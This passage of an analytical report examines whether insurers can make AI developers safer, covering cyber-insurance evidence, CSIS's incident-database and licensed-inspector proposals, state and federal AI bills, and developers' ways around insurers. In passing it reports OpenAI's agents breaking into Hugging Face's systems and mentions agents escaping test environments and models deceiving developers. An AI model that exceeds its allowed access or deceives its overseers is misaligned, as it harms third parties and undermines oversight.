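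Whether the requirements reduced losses is a separate question, and the evidence on MFA itself is mixed. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) examined business accounts that showed suspicious activity and found that accounts with MFA were much more secure than those without it, and that authenticating by phone app was more secure than by text message. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes one of the apps. Woods told the regulators about a study that found 99 percent fewer compromised accounts with MFA.

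Claims data show a much smaller benefit from multi-factor authentication (MFA). The broker Marsh found in 2023 that organisations using MFA broadly were about 29 percent less likely to suffer a successful attack. Organisations that installed urgent software fixes within seven days were half as likely to have an incident. Those that applied secure settings to servers and other systems (hardening) were a sixth as likely to have a breach, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Woods said 10 other safeguards were more strongly linked to fewer claims than MFA was.

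Both results can be right, because MFA may protect an account almost completely while the attacker gets in through outdated software or an overlooked account. Insurance Business' *Key controls linked to decreased risk of cyber incidents* also explains that Marsh matched claims with its clients' own answers to a questionnaire. Some of the companies that reported having a safeguard may therefore have installed it badly.

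The same data can make a safeguard look better than it is. Marsh repeated the exercise in 2025 and linked having a plan for responding to attacks with a 13 percent lower risk, according to TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025). A plan for what to do after an attack can't do much to stop one from succeeding. Marsh says that planning improves a company's everyday security, according to Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*. The link is at least as likely to exist because well-run companies have both a plan and good security.

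Measuring insurers' effect would require comparing companies whose insurer forced them to adopt a safeguard with similar companies whose insurer did not, and none of these studies does that. A 2021 review by Woods and Rainer Böhme, quoted in slides from the same NAIC meeting, concluded that the available research could not show companies which security measures reduce harm. The Marsh analyses have since added useful numbers, but these are still correlations.

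The record gives some reason to think that several of insurers' common requirements help, but very little to suggest that insurers discovered them or know how much they help. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers start from a worse position, since people agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming (paying experts to attack a system). The accounting agent's policy requires a human to approve any deletion, and this condition might be an AI version of multi-factor authentication. An insurer could already require it, but a tired employee who approves every request would also satisfy the condition.

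Cyber insurers may even have made some people less safe by paying ransoms. Avraham and Porat argue that the payments finance further attacks, which increase demand for insurance. Paying can be the cheapest option for both the client and the insurer, but the next victim bears the cost. Trout sees the same problem in kidnap insurance. Anecdotal evidence suggests that banning such insurance may have reduced kidnappings, although insurers in some important markets have worked hard to avoid encouraging kidnappers.

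### Lower liability without less harm

A liability insurer pays only when its client is legally responsible for harm, so it can save money either by preventing the harm or by making responsibility harder to prove. Trout, who broadly supports using insurers as regulators, calls the second the most severe way the idea can fail. For example, destroying records of negligence makes a company less likely to lose in court without making anyone safer.

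Research on the policies that employers buy against claims by their own staff found that insurers concentrated more on teaching employers how to avoid being sued than on making workplaces healthier. Insurers might even resist a new safeguard if its adoption would lead courts to expect it of all their clients.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, found that companies hit by a cyberattack commonly hire a law firm, which helps choose and direct the technical investigators. American courts often treat a lawyer's communications with a client as privileged, so opponents in a lawsuit can't demand to see them. The lawyers hope to extend this protection to the investigators' findings. Insurers helped create this arrangement, and one investigator said that the emergency numbers on many cyber policies go straight to a law firm.

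Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator said lawyers wanted a formal report in under 5 percent of cases, because it would have to list everything the victim had done wrong. Many lawyers blamed court rulings in 2020, including one about a breach at the bank Capital One, that made them doubt reports would stay confidential. One lawyer said the share of cases with written reports had fallen from about three-quarters to a quarter or less.

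Insurers almost never received the investigators' findings in writing. Lawyers usually briefed them by phone, and a broker described lawyers who showed slides but wouldn't let insurers photograph the screen. Insurers tolerated this partly because they would have to pay if a leaked report helped somebody sue their client. Several people thought insurers also feared losing business if they demanded more. One underwriter, who had overhauled an insurer's approach to ransomware after heavy losses in 2020, admitted relying on personal judgement because there was no real data.

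The reports that exist are also unrepresentative, because some lawyers were more willing to allow one when the victim's security had been good. They therefore leave out many of the failures that insurers most need to learn from.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and they did not speak to victims' in-house lawyers. But they did speak to lawyers at 70 percent of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, so they covered much of this specialised field. They also found signs of change. One insurer had drafted a policy that would require clients to hand over all such reports, and another had refused to pay a claim until it received one.

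An AI developer's lawyers would have similar reasons for caution after an accident. Suppose the accounting agent corrupted its clients' records because an engineer had turned off the approval step to make the agent faster. A written account of this would let the insurer require every developer it covers to lock that setting, but it would also help the accounting firms prove negligence.

Trout thinks strict liability would reduce this conflict. In an ordinary negligence case, the accounting firms would have to show that the developer was careless, which makes the engineer's decision worth hiding. Under strict liability, they would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. The insurer would then gain less from spending on lawyers, and preventing accidents would become a better use of its money.

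The developer could still dispute the cause. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write a program to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, and even if the developer's records could prove it, the developer would have a reason to keep quiet.

Strict liability could also make cover harder to get. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that a stringent form of strict liability would make insurance far more expensive and could harm the people the liability is supposed to protect. Insurers might respond by excluding the liability altogether, as many cyber insurers did with state-sponsored attacks, and they would then have no financial reason to prevent the accidents they had excluded.

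## The case that insurers first need public data and licensed inspectors

Some people accept the sceptics' account of cyber insurance and still think insurers could make AI developers safer, provided that governments first supply what the market has not. CSIS has published the fullest version of this argument. It says cyber insurance grew into a large business over about 20 years, but insurers never found a way to check what clients told them, never systematically pooled their records of attacks and never agreed on standards that an inspector could apply. CSIS wants public bodies to fill these gaps for AI before the market settles into the same habits. (The nonprofit Fathom paid for the research. Fathom also developed the model for IVOs, the licensed inspectors that the paper recommends.)

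CSIS says that most insurers currently regulate AI "by withdrawal", which means excluding it from their cover. An insurer can require a human to approve the accounting agent's deletions only if it covers the agent. According to CSIS, insurers of cars, workplaces and pollution eventually offered cover to clients who accepted their safety terms. AI insurers might do the same, but if they take as long as cyber insurers did, the market will mature in about 2046.

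The argument depends on why cyber insurers checked so little. If they lacked the means, public data and inspectors would help a lot. But Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover. More data won't make an insurer less afraid of annoying its clients.

Rivals can undercut an insurer that pays for testing, which gives insurers one reason not to investigate AI developers. Public information would at least remove that reason if every insurer used the same source, because none would have testing costs that its rivals avoided.

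### A shared record of incidents

CSIS's first proposal is a national database of AI incidents at NIST, the US standards agency. It would be modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of reports a year about near misses that the regulator would otherwise never hear of. They report because NASA removes identifying details and filing gives them some protection from enforcement.

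In the AI version, companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, in exchange for confidentiality and some legal protection. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, where they have the most to fear from disclosure.

The compulsory track would probably need an act of Congress, and CSIS wants that act to keep the reports out of lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. This protection would give developers' lawyers less reason to discourage written reports, as lawyers for hacked companies have done. It could also deprive victims of evidence, unless the act protected only the reports and still let courts obtain the developer's underlying records.

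People who disagree about insurers' role agree that insurers need more data. In July 2026, 37 co-authors from insurers, the broker Aon, AI developers and research bodies proposed a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reporting, because they don't expect insurers to collect the data themselves.

An underwriter pricing the accounting agent would look up how often similar agents had corrupted records and how much the damage cost. Suppose 2,000 accounting firms use such agents, and the database shows 20 cases in a year at an average of \$200,000 each. If the firms reported every case, each firm has a 1 percent chance of a case per year, and a developer with 500 client firms should expect to cause \$1 million in losses a year. If they reported only one case in five, the expected loss is \$5 million. The underwriter can't tell from a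 voluntary database what share of cases the firms reported, and somebody would also have to count the firms that use the agents.

The database would need to record causes as well as costs. CSIS points out that known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an error by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's \$1.5 billion copyright settlement. A chatbot's mistake and a copyright dispute have little in common, although CSIS presents them as the same kind of failure, and an average of the two losses would be useless to an underwriter.

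The bargain offered to pilots may be hard to copy, because the aviation regulator can promise a pilot leniency but NIST can't stop anyone from suing an AI developer. CSIS says the voluntary track needs no legislation, yet without legislation the legal protection would be weak. Anonymity is also harder to protect because only a handful of companies build the largest models. A detailed report might reveal which company wrote it, and a vaguer one might not help an underwriter.

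CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that a system invented a medical code. The argument holds for ordinary mistakes at businesses that use AI, but a developer's own incidents can be more sensitive. A report on how an agent escaped its test environment, for example, might help someone repeat the escape.

### An inspector's report on one developer

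Even with a good database, an underwriter would know only how often accounting agents go wrong in general. CSIS would have an IVO test this developer's agent against a published standard to find out whether it is better or worse than average. A useful report would include who can switch off the approval step and how often testers managed to delete records without approval.

CSIS thinks the standards that inspectors apply matter as much as the inspectors themselves, and takes fire safety as its model. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write model safety codes. State and local governments adopt the codes as law, and insurers base their prices partly on how strictly each community enforces them. CSIS wants NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, to bring together the groups now drafting AI standards and get them to agree on definitions and tests.

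One insurer has started without waiting for the government. AIUC, Trout's employer, covers only AI agents certified against its own standard, AIUC-1, and outside evaluators check them every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a policyholder in February 2026. This is some evidence that public bodies don't have to act first, at least where a company needs insurance to win customers.

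Compulsory inspections would also help insurers that have passed on so much of their risk that paying for their own inspections isn't worthwhile. If the law made the developer pay for an inspection, these insurers would only have to read the report. But every insurer might then rely on the same report and miss whatever the inspector missed.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

States have so far made outside inspections compulsory or set up official approval for the inspectors, but none has done both.

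Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to get outside audits and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS objects that Illinois does not license the auditors, set standards for their independence or give their findings any legal effect, so a developer could pick its own reviewer and file the paperwork. CSIS makes the same objection to New York, although IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the audits as the main difference between the Illinois bill and the New York and California laws.

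Connecticut's Public Act 26-100, signed in June, lets the state's consumer protection department license up to five IVOs in a pilot that begins in July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and a certificate will count in their favour in court. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would go further. Courts would presume that a certified company was not liable unless there was clear and convincing evidence that it had committed intentional misconduct, misled the IVO or concealed risks discovered later.

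An insurer might give a discount for such a certificate even if it prevented no accidents. If the certificate cut a developer's chance of losing a lawsuit from 60 percent to 45 percent, the insurer's expected payouts would fall by a quarter, even though just as many people would be harmed.

California's governor approved SB 813 on September 9, without liability protection for certified developers, according to the official text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This conflicts with Weil, who wrote in July that the bill had failed, and with CSIS, which describes it as a bill that would protect certified developers from liability. Earlier versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), included a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The final law says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

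SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, according to Sen. McNerney's office, but the state has until January 2028 to decide how it will choose IVOs, and no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (CIO Dive reported the signing of both). Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence. These reports would help an underwriter judge the IVO, but the law does not require them to include its findings about any developer. CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could use existing powers to encourage lower premiums for certified systems.

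The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, is the closest thing to CSIS's design. It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their published safety plans. Developers with more than \$5 billion in revenue and at least \$10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

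An underwriter could read a redacted copy of the yearly audit, which the developer would have to publish. The IVO's reports, due at least every six months, would go to the Commerce Department and the developer. An insurer that wanted to see one would have to ask the developer.

The bill's incident reports would be less useful to insurers. Developers would file them confidentially within 72 hours, and the government would give Congress anonymous, aggregated information once a year. The reports would cover stolen models, loss of control, some cases of a model deceiving its developer, and disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than \$1 billion in property damage. The accounting agent's \$80 million accident would probably not qualify, so they would leave out many of the losses that a \$50 million policy is meant to cover.

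The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois SB 315 among the laws the Act targets. The Connecticut and California schemes are voluntary, so the Act would probably leave them in place.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and it is unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

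### Who the inspector works for

Weil objects that an IVO chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. CSIS replies that nobody supervised the credit-rating agencies, whereas IVOs would need a public licence. It adds that Connecticut and Ohio would both forbid IVO staff to own shares in the companies they inspect or to work for them. Under California's law, an IVO's fee can't depend on its findings, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for the yearly auditors. But none of this removes an IVO's incentive to keep its client. An IVO that charges \$5 million a year, pass or fail, still loses \$20 million over the next four years if the developer switches to a rival after a harsh report.

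The threat of losing its licence might matter more to an IVO. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Fathom praises the bill for combining revocation with competition between IVOs.

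An IVO with several clients would lose them all if it lost its licence, so it has a strong reason to be careful. But officials would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards had been adequate, and Weil doubts they can. IVOs might also protect themselves by listing every weakness they could think of, leaving an underwriter to guess which ones matter.

Weil would prefer that the insurer hire the inspector. CSIS thinks insurers and IVOs can work together, since an insurer that relies on an IVO's report still risks its own money on the policy. California's law is compatible with both ideas, because it allows the inspected company to pay the IVO but does not require it to. The FRONTIER Act makes the developer hire the IVO, though Weil thinks Congress could amend the bill to link it to insurance.

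An inspector hired by the insurer would have less reason to please the developer, but might also see less. The FRONTIER Act would entitle an IVO to unredacted records and access to staff and systems, while an insurer's inspector would see only what the developer agreed to show. An insurer whose policy limit is \$50 million also has little reason to pay for tests of whether a model could cause a \$1 billion disaster, which is the kind of risk the bill would require IVOs to assess. The insurer could spend less by making cover conditional on seeing the IVO report that the developer already has.

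## Whether a large developer has to do what its insurer asks

An insurer that wants a better approval system on the accounting agent can charge the developer more until it installs one, or refuse to cover the agent. A start-up that needs insurance to win contracts would probably comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more money and several ways to manage without the insurer.

### What a premium can pay for

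Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few of them might sell a large developer catastrophe cover for about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit a year. A policy with a \$50 million limit would then cost \$3 million to \$5 million a year. That is expensive compared with cyber insurance, which typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which typically costs 0.3 to 3 percent.

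Anthropic took in \$16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, an annual rate of about \$67 billion. A \$5 million premium is less than 0.01 percent of that. One quarter may be misleading because Anthropic has grown so fast, but the premium looks small on older figures too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives revenue of \$16.3 billion for the first half of the year, and at that pace \$5 million would be under 0.02 percent of annual revenue.

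If the insurer offered to halve the premium in return for better safeguards, Anthropic would save at most \$2.5 million a year. That might persuade it to adopt a safeguard costing a couple of million dollars, particularly if its engineers already wanted it, but not to postpone a new model. If the model would raise sales by 5 percent, each month's delay would cost Anthropic about \$280 million in revenue, more than 50 times the whole annual premium.

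Trout would like the law to require policies of \$2 billion or more. At a premium of 10 percent, such a policy costs \$200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter, so the premium would take nearly 3 percent of its operating profit. Halving the premium would save \$100 million, enough to pay 100 safety researchers \$1 million each, but that would make up for only about 11 days of delay to the new model. All of this depends on an insurer being willing to sell the policy at 10 percent, and Trout expects the market to fail at much above \$500 million.

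Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep \$20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. An insurance premium differs from a cash reserve because the company doesn't get to keep the money. But if he is right, a \$200 million premium would matter little to executives who believe they are in a race to decide humanity's future.

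### Ways around an insurer

An insurer's refusal to cover a developer could hurt more than a high price, but only if the developer needs the policy. Large companies often buy insurance they could afford to do without, and Trout explains that they are partly paying for help with claims and accident prevention. A company that buys for that reason can drop an insurer whose help becomes a nuisance. Trout also notes that overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance, so the developer that most needs an outside check may be the most willing to go without one.

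A developer can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this, according to CSIS, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform liabilities since the 2010s.

Suppose the accounting agent's developer puts \$100 million into a captive, which sells the developer the \$50 million policy. When the agent corrupts the clients' records, the captive pays out \$50 million, and the developer owns a captive worth \$50 million less. CSIS calls this a "balance sheet partition". The captive's staff could insist on a better approval system, but they work for the developer, and Trout expects a captive to accept whatever risk its parent wants to take. He also lists lighter demands for information as one of the attractions of owning a captive.

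With a captive, an outside insurer has a stake in the risk only if the captive buys reinsurance. If the captive passes \$40 million of the \$50 million risk to a reinsurer, the reinsurer has a reason to ask who can switch the approval system off.

A developer that prefers to buy insurance can look for a less demanding insurer with its broker's help. In October 2026 the head of Marsh's insurance brokerage sent leading insurers a letter saying Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The letter concerned exclusions, but a broker could give the same advice to a client who dislikes a safety condition.

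A developer's ability to shop around depends on the market. Trout suggests that insurers may demand less when they are competing hard for business, and have more power to impose safety requirements when cover is scarce. Large AI policies are scarce now, which should favour the insurers. But a developer that wants \$300 million of cover, with at most \$50 million from each insurer, needs at least six insurers. If one withdraws over a safety condition, the developer loses at most a sixth of its cover.

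### Owing less in the first place

Contracts can shrink the liability a developer needs to insure. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. Intellectual property claims are an exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against them.

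Suppose 400 accounting firms each pay \$20,000 a year for the agent, and it causes them \$80 million in losses, or \$200,000 each. If the contract caps liability at twelve months of fees, each firm can recover only \$20,000. The developer then owes \$8 million in total. It pays the first \$5 million, and its insurer pays the other \$3 million. The firms bear the remaining \$72 million.

The cap also removes the financial reason to prevent the accident. The better approval system still costs \$3 million a year and prevents an average of \$4 million of harm a year, but it would save the developer and its insurer only \$400,000 a year between them, so neither would pay for it.

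The accounting firms' own insurers might have to pay much of the \$72 million. They could insist that a human approve every deletion, but they couldn't redesign the agent. Customers also have trouble negotiating better terms. CSIS says large companies routinely report accepting terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because there are so few developers to choose from. It also cites a December 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that found most UK businesses face standard clauses shifting liability away from the large developers.

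A liability cap binds only the customers who agreed to it. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so OpenAI couldn't use a twelve-month cap to limit its liability if Hugging Face sued. Hugging Face has asked for a full log of the agents' actions and \$100 million of computing power for community defences, and CSIS reports that OpenAI has not agreed. Because people and companies without a contract can sue for all their losses, a developer's insurer has more reason to prevent accidents that hurt them than accidents that hurt customers.

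### Who else wants to see a policy

An insurer's refusal can cost a developer far more than the policy is worth if others, such as customers, require the developer to be insured. Suppose customers who bring in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would leave if it lost its cover. An insurer that withdrew a policy that costs \$5 million would then put \$6.7 billion of yearly sales at risk.

Shipping shows how powerful an insurance requirement can be. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance for spills and collisions, and tankers can't unload there without it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and CSIS reports that Iran's oil exports plummeted.

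Business customers often demand proof of insurance too. According to Trout, general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to large companies. But most of these policies neither mention AI nor price its risk. Proof of insurance therefore shows that a developer has an insurer, but that insurer may never have asked how the model works.

The policyholder lawyers in Bloomberg Law suggest that companies write insurance requirements into their contracts with AI vendors. A customer could require a policy that explicitly covers AI losses, which would give specialist insurers some power. But OpenAI probably wouldn't agree to this for customers who can't even get the twelve-month cap lifted.

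Investors have so far been less insistent on insurance than oil ports. A specialist policy can reassure them, since insurers often run simulations of an AI tool before covering it. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, told the Wall Street Journal that the share offerings planned by Anthropic and OpenAI were drawing attention to gaps in their cover. Despite Anthropic's warning about uninsured losses, investors reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Shareholders who want Anthropic to buy more insurance may also struggle to make it do so because, on thezvi's reading of the filing, a special class of share leaves the founders largely in charge.

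Executives may listen more closely to the insurer that protects them personally, because they can fear having to pay out of their own pockets even when the company has billions. But Trout cites a 2006 study by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, which found that directors and officers (D&O) insurers often fail to take steps that would meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing.

A law can require insurance, as nearly every US state has done for drivers, beginning with Massachusetts in 1927. Trout's \$2 billion requirement for AI developers is only a proposal, and he expects the largest companies to satisfy any such law through captive insurers unless the law prohibits this.

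Brokers and insurers told the Wall Street Journal that insurance could help police AI by making guardrails a condition of cover. The newspaper gives no example of a condition or a refusal that changed what a developer did. Trout and colleagues give none involving a large developer either, although AIUC would gain from publicising one. The closest example is ElevenLabs, which had to meet AIUC's standard to get its policy, but it may already have had the required safeguards and is much smaller than OpenAI. Insurers may have won concessions from large developers in private, but so far the claims about their power over those companies are mostly predictions.

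### Insurers with ties to developers

Even if a developer can't ignore its insurer, the insurer might be reluctant to press it. AIUC has unusually close ties to the companies it might have to confront. Kvist, its chief executive, used to be a product lead at Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. His co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, was an insurance partner at the consultancy McKinsey and chief operating officer of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He is also on METR's board.

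In July 2026 AIUC published a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CSIS, the report estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover that nobody had priced. Aon gives a similar figure for AI risks generally, so the estimate may well be right. It also helps AIUC make the case for its own policies, which name and price the risk.

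These ties don't show that AIUC would go easy on Anthropic or OpenAI, and the policyholder CSIS names is a different company, ElevenLabs. The ties would matter more if AIUC insured either developer, because its staff would then be judging former colleagues and co-authors. An insurer in that position could address part of the concern by publicly disclosing whether its founders own shares in the developers it covers.

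AIUC also sells both a safety standard, AIUC-1, and insurance for the agents that meet it. A strict standard would leave it with fewer customers, but a lax one would lead to more claims, which should keep AIUC careful if it pays them itself. Some firms that sell AI insurance don't pay the claims. Armilla, a competitor, is a managing general agent, meaning it chooses the risks and writes the policies while other insurers cover the losses. Such a firm usually earns a commission on premiums, so bad judgement hurts it mainly by driving those insurers away. AIUC has backing from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, so anyone assessing its independence would want to know how it and its backers divide the losses.

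The defence of these arrangements is that insurers need people who understand the largest models, and many of those people learned about them at the companies that build them. An insurer that hired none of them would have to take more of what developers told it on trust. Trout points to American Nuclear Insurers, which keeps nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, regularly inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on the results. He suggests that AI developers could lend engineers to an insurer they jointly owned, as nuclear companies have done. He says that even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

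American Nuclear Insurers has an advantage that AIUC lacks. It has a monopoly on some of the insurance that the law requires nuclear plants to carry, so an operator that dislikes its inspectors can't take that business to a rival. Its engineers might still be lenient with people they used to work with, but they don't have to worry about losing the account.

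## What an underwriter can find out without the developer's help

Insurers usually base prices on past claims. They estimate how often claims happen (the frequency) and their average cost (the severity), then multiply the two. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 delivery vans, whose drivers cause 500 accidents in a year at an average cost of \$8,000. The frequency is 5 percent, so the expected loss is \$400 per van. With that many accidents, luck alone would rarely shift the frequency by more than half a percentage point. The insurer adjusts for whatever has changed since, such as the price of repairs, and adds its loading.

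An underwriter can't precisely estimate the chance of a catastrophe at the largest AI developers from past losses, because there are only a handful of these companies and they have sold AI products for only a few years. Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophic loss, giving 20 developer-years of records. If each developer's chance of such a loss is *p* a year, the chance of seeing none in that period is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 14 percent. The underwriter can therefore be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance per developer is below about 14 percent, but it could be anywhere from there down to almost zero.

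If a catastrophe would use up the whole limit of a \$500 million policy, the expected loss is therefore between almost nothing and \$70 million a year. The insurers Trout spoke to might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit, or \$30 million to \$50 million. Twenty developer-years without a catastrophe are too little data to tell whether that price would bring in large profits or lose money on average.

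Waiting for more data doesn't help much. Bringing the upper figure down to 1 percent would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years for five developers. Older years also become less relevant, because a developer that sells only a chatbot runs different risks from one that sells agents able to delete files. If only the latest year is comparable, the underwriter has just five developer-years of data, and the upper figure rises from 14 percent to 45 percent. Even these figures hold only if every developer runs the same risk and their accidents are unrelated.

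Cyber insurance has a much longer record, but that record can go out of date quickly. In 2018, attackers took more than two years on average to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. In 2026, they took roughly 10 hours, according to data cited by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and reported in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). A cyber insurer that relied on claims from 2018 would greatly overestimate how long its clients have to install a fix.

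### Lawsuits, incident counts and opinions

Smaller AI losses are better documented. CSIS cites Testudo's count, in which the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 2024.

An underwriter can't calculate a frequency from either figure. A cumulative count can only go up, and some of the lawsuits will fail. The underwriter would also need to know how much people used AI. If use doubled while incidents rose by 55 percent, incidents per use fell.

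The severity figures are no easier to use. CSIS's examples include \$25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives and a \$110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries. Criminals took Arup's money, so an underwriter can infer little from that loss about what the maker of an AI model would owe. The Google figure is the amount claimed, and Google may end up paying a very different amount.

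The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, surveyed opinion on AI loss scenarios in mid-2025 because it had no credible underwriting or claims data (*Understanding AI Exposures*, 2026). Almost all of the 144 respondents were underwriters (CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*). They thought AI could do the most damage through bad professional advice, and considered a product recall caused by AI highly unlikely for now (Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*).

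These answers show what worried underwriters in 2025, but nobody can calculate a premium from them. The survey also asked only about losses that AI might cause, not losses it might prevent. The association admits, in a passage CSIS quotes, that the answers mostly reflect opinions, partly because "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data on it. The lack of data may also hide some of the claims that insurers need to learn from. For example, an insurer that never asks whether an accountant uses an AI agent may record a loss caused by the agent as an ordinary mistake.

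### Nine criteria for an insurable risk

Insurers' standard test of whether they can cover a new kind of risk is a set of nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

Five of the criteria concern whether an insurer can calculate and bear the risk. Losses should happen at random, and often enough for insurers to learn from them. The average loss should be moderate and the largest possible loss manageable. The policyholder shouldn't know much more about the risk than the insurer does.

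Two more conditions concern the market. Premiums must cover the insurer's costs but remain affordable, and policy limits must be high enough for the buyer and low enough for the insurer. The last two conditions are that the law must permit the cover and that the cover must be consistent with public policy. An insurer shouldn't, for example, pay for deliberate defamation.

The main obstacles to insuring generative AI are the largest possible loss, the average loss and the gap in information, according to the summary of *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). The full report explains that faulty code from a widely used model could disrupt services across an economy, and that fines and damaged reputations could make even a typical loss expensive.

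The Geneva Association is more optimistic about loss frequency. It thinks there are too few data now but expects enough losses in the medium term. CSIS lists loss frequency as one of the three outright failures in its key judgments, but its detailed discussion lists the average loss instead. The detailed discussion matches the original.

The association calls its ratings "inherently subjective" and offers them as a starting point for discussion. The ratings also cover all kinds of businesses that use or sell generative AI, and some would be different for a company like OpenAI. Thousands of businesses may use AI to answer customers' questions, so their insurers can expect regular small claims to learn from. Insurers of the largest developers will have far fewer policyholders to learn from, and the largest possible loss is greater.

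The association also surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. Businesses that used generative AI most often, or had suffered severe failures with it, were keener to buy cover. Carrier Management (2025) reports this as a warning about adverse selection. The result fits adverse selection, but a company that has just had an expensive accident may have learned that it needs insurance. An insurer can partly protect itself by asking about past accidents, if the company answers fully.

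### Five sources of information

At an industry panel in 2025, a Gallagher Re executive named Scarratt asked whether insurers should price AI liability from lawsuits or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them" (The Royal Gazette). Plugging in requires somebody's permission, but a cyber insurer can learn a fair amount without it, for instance by checking whether a company's public website runs outdated software. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the Geneva Association report that there is little comparable information about AI because it mostly sits inside individual companies.

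An underwriter assessing a developer has five main sources, and the developer has some control over most of them:

| Source | Who chooses the test or question | Who grants access | Who can withhold the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application answers | The insurer | The developer | The developer |
| System card | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless a law requires publication |
| Outside evaluation | The evaluator, within limits agreed with the developer | The developer, if the model isn't public | The evaluator, or the developer if their contract allows it |
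| Incident report | Nobody | Whoever notices the incident | The developer or the victim |
| The insurer's own tests | The insurer | Anyone can test a public model, but only the developer can open its records and unreleased models | The insurer |

A developer's answers on an insurance application depend on what it has measured. An underwriter considering cover for an accounting agent might ask how often the agent deleted records without approval last year. A developer that never tracked such deletions can truthfully reply that it knows of none. The law penalises some false answers, but those penalties don't help the underwriter when the developer lacks the information.

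**System cards** are reports that developers publish with a new model, describing its abilities, test results and safeguards. An underwriter can read one for free, and it may be longer than any application form. But the developer decides which tests to run, how hard to try to make the model fail, and what to publish.

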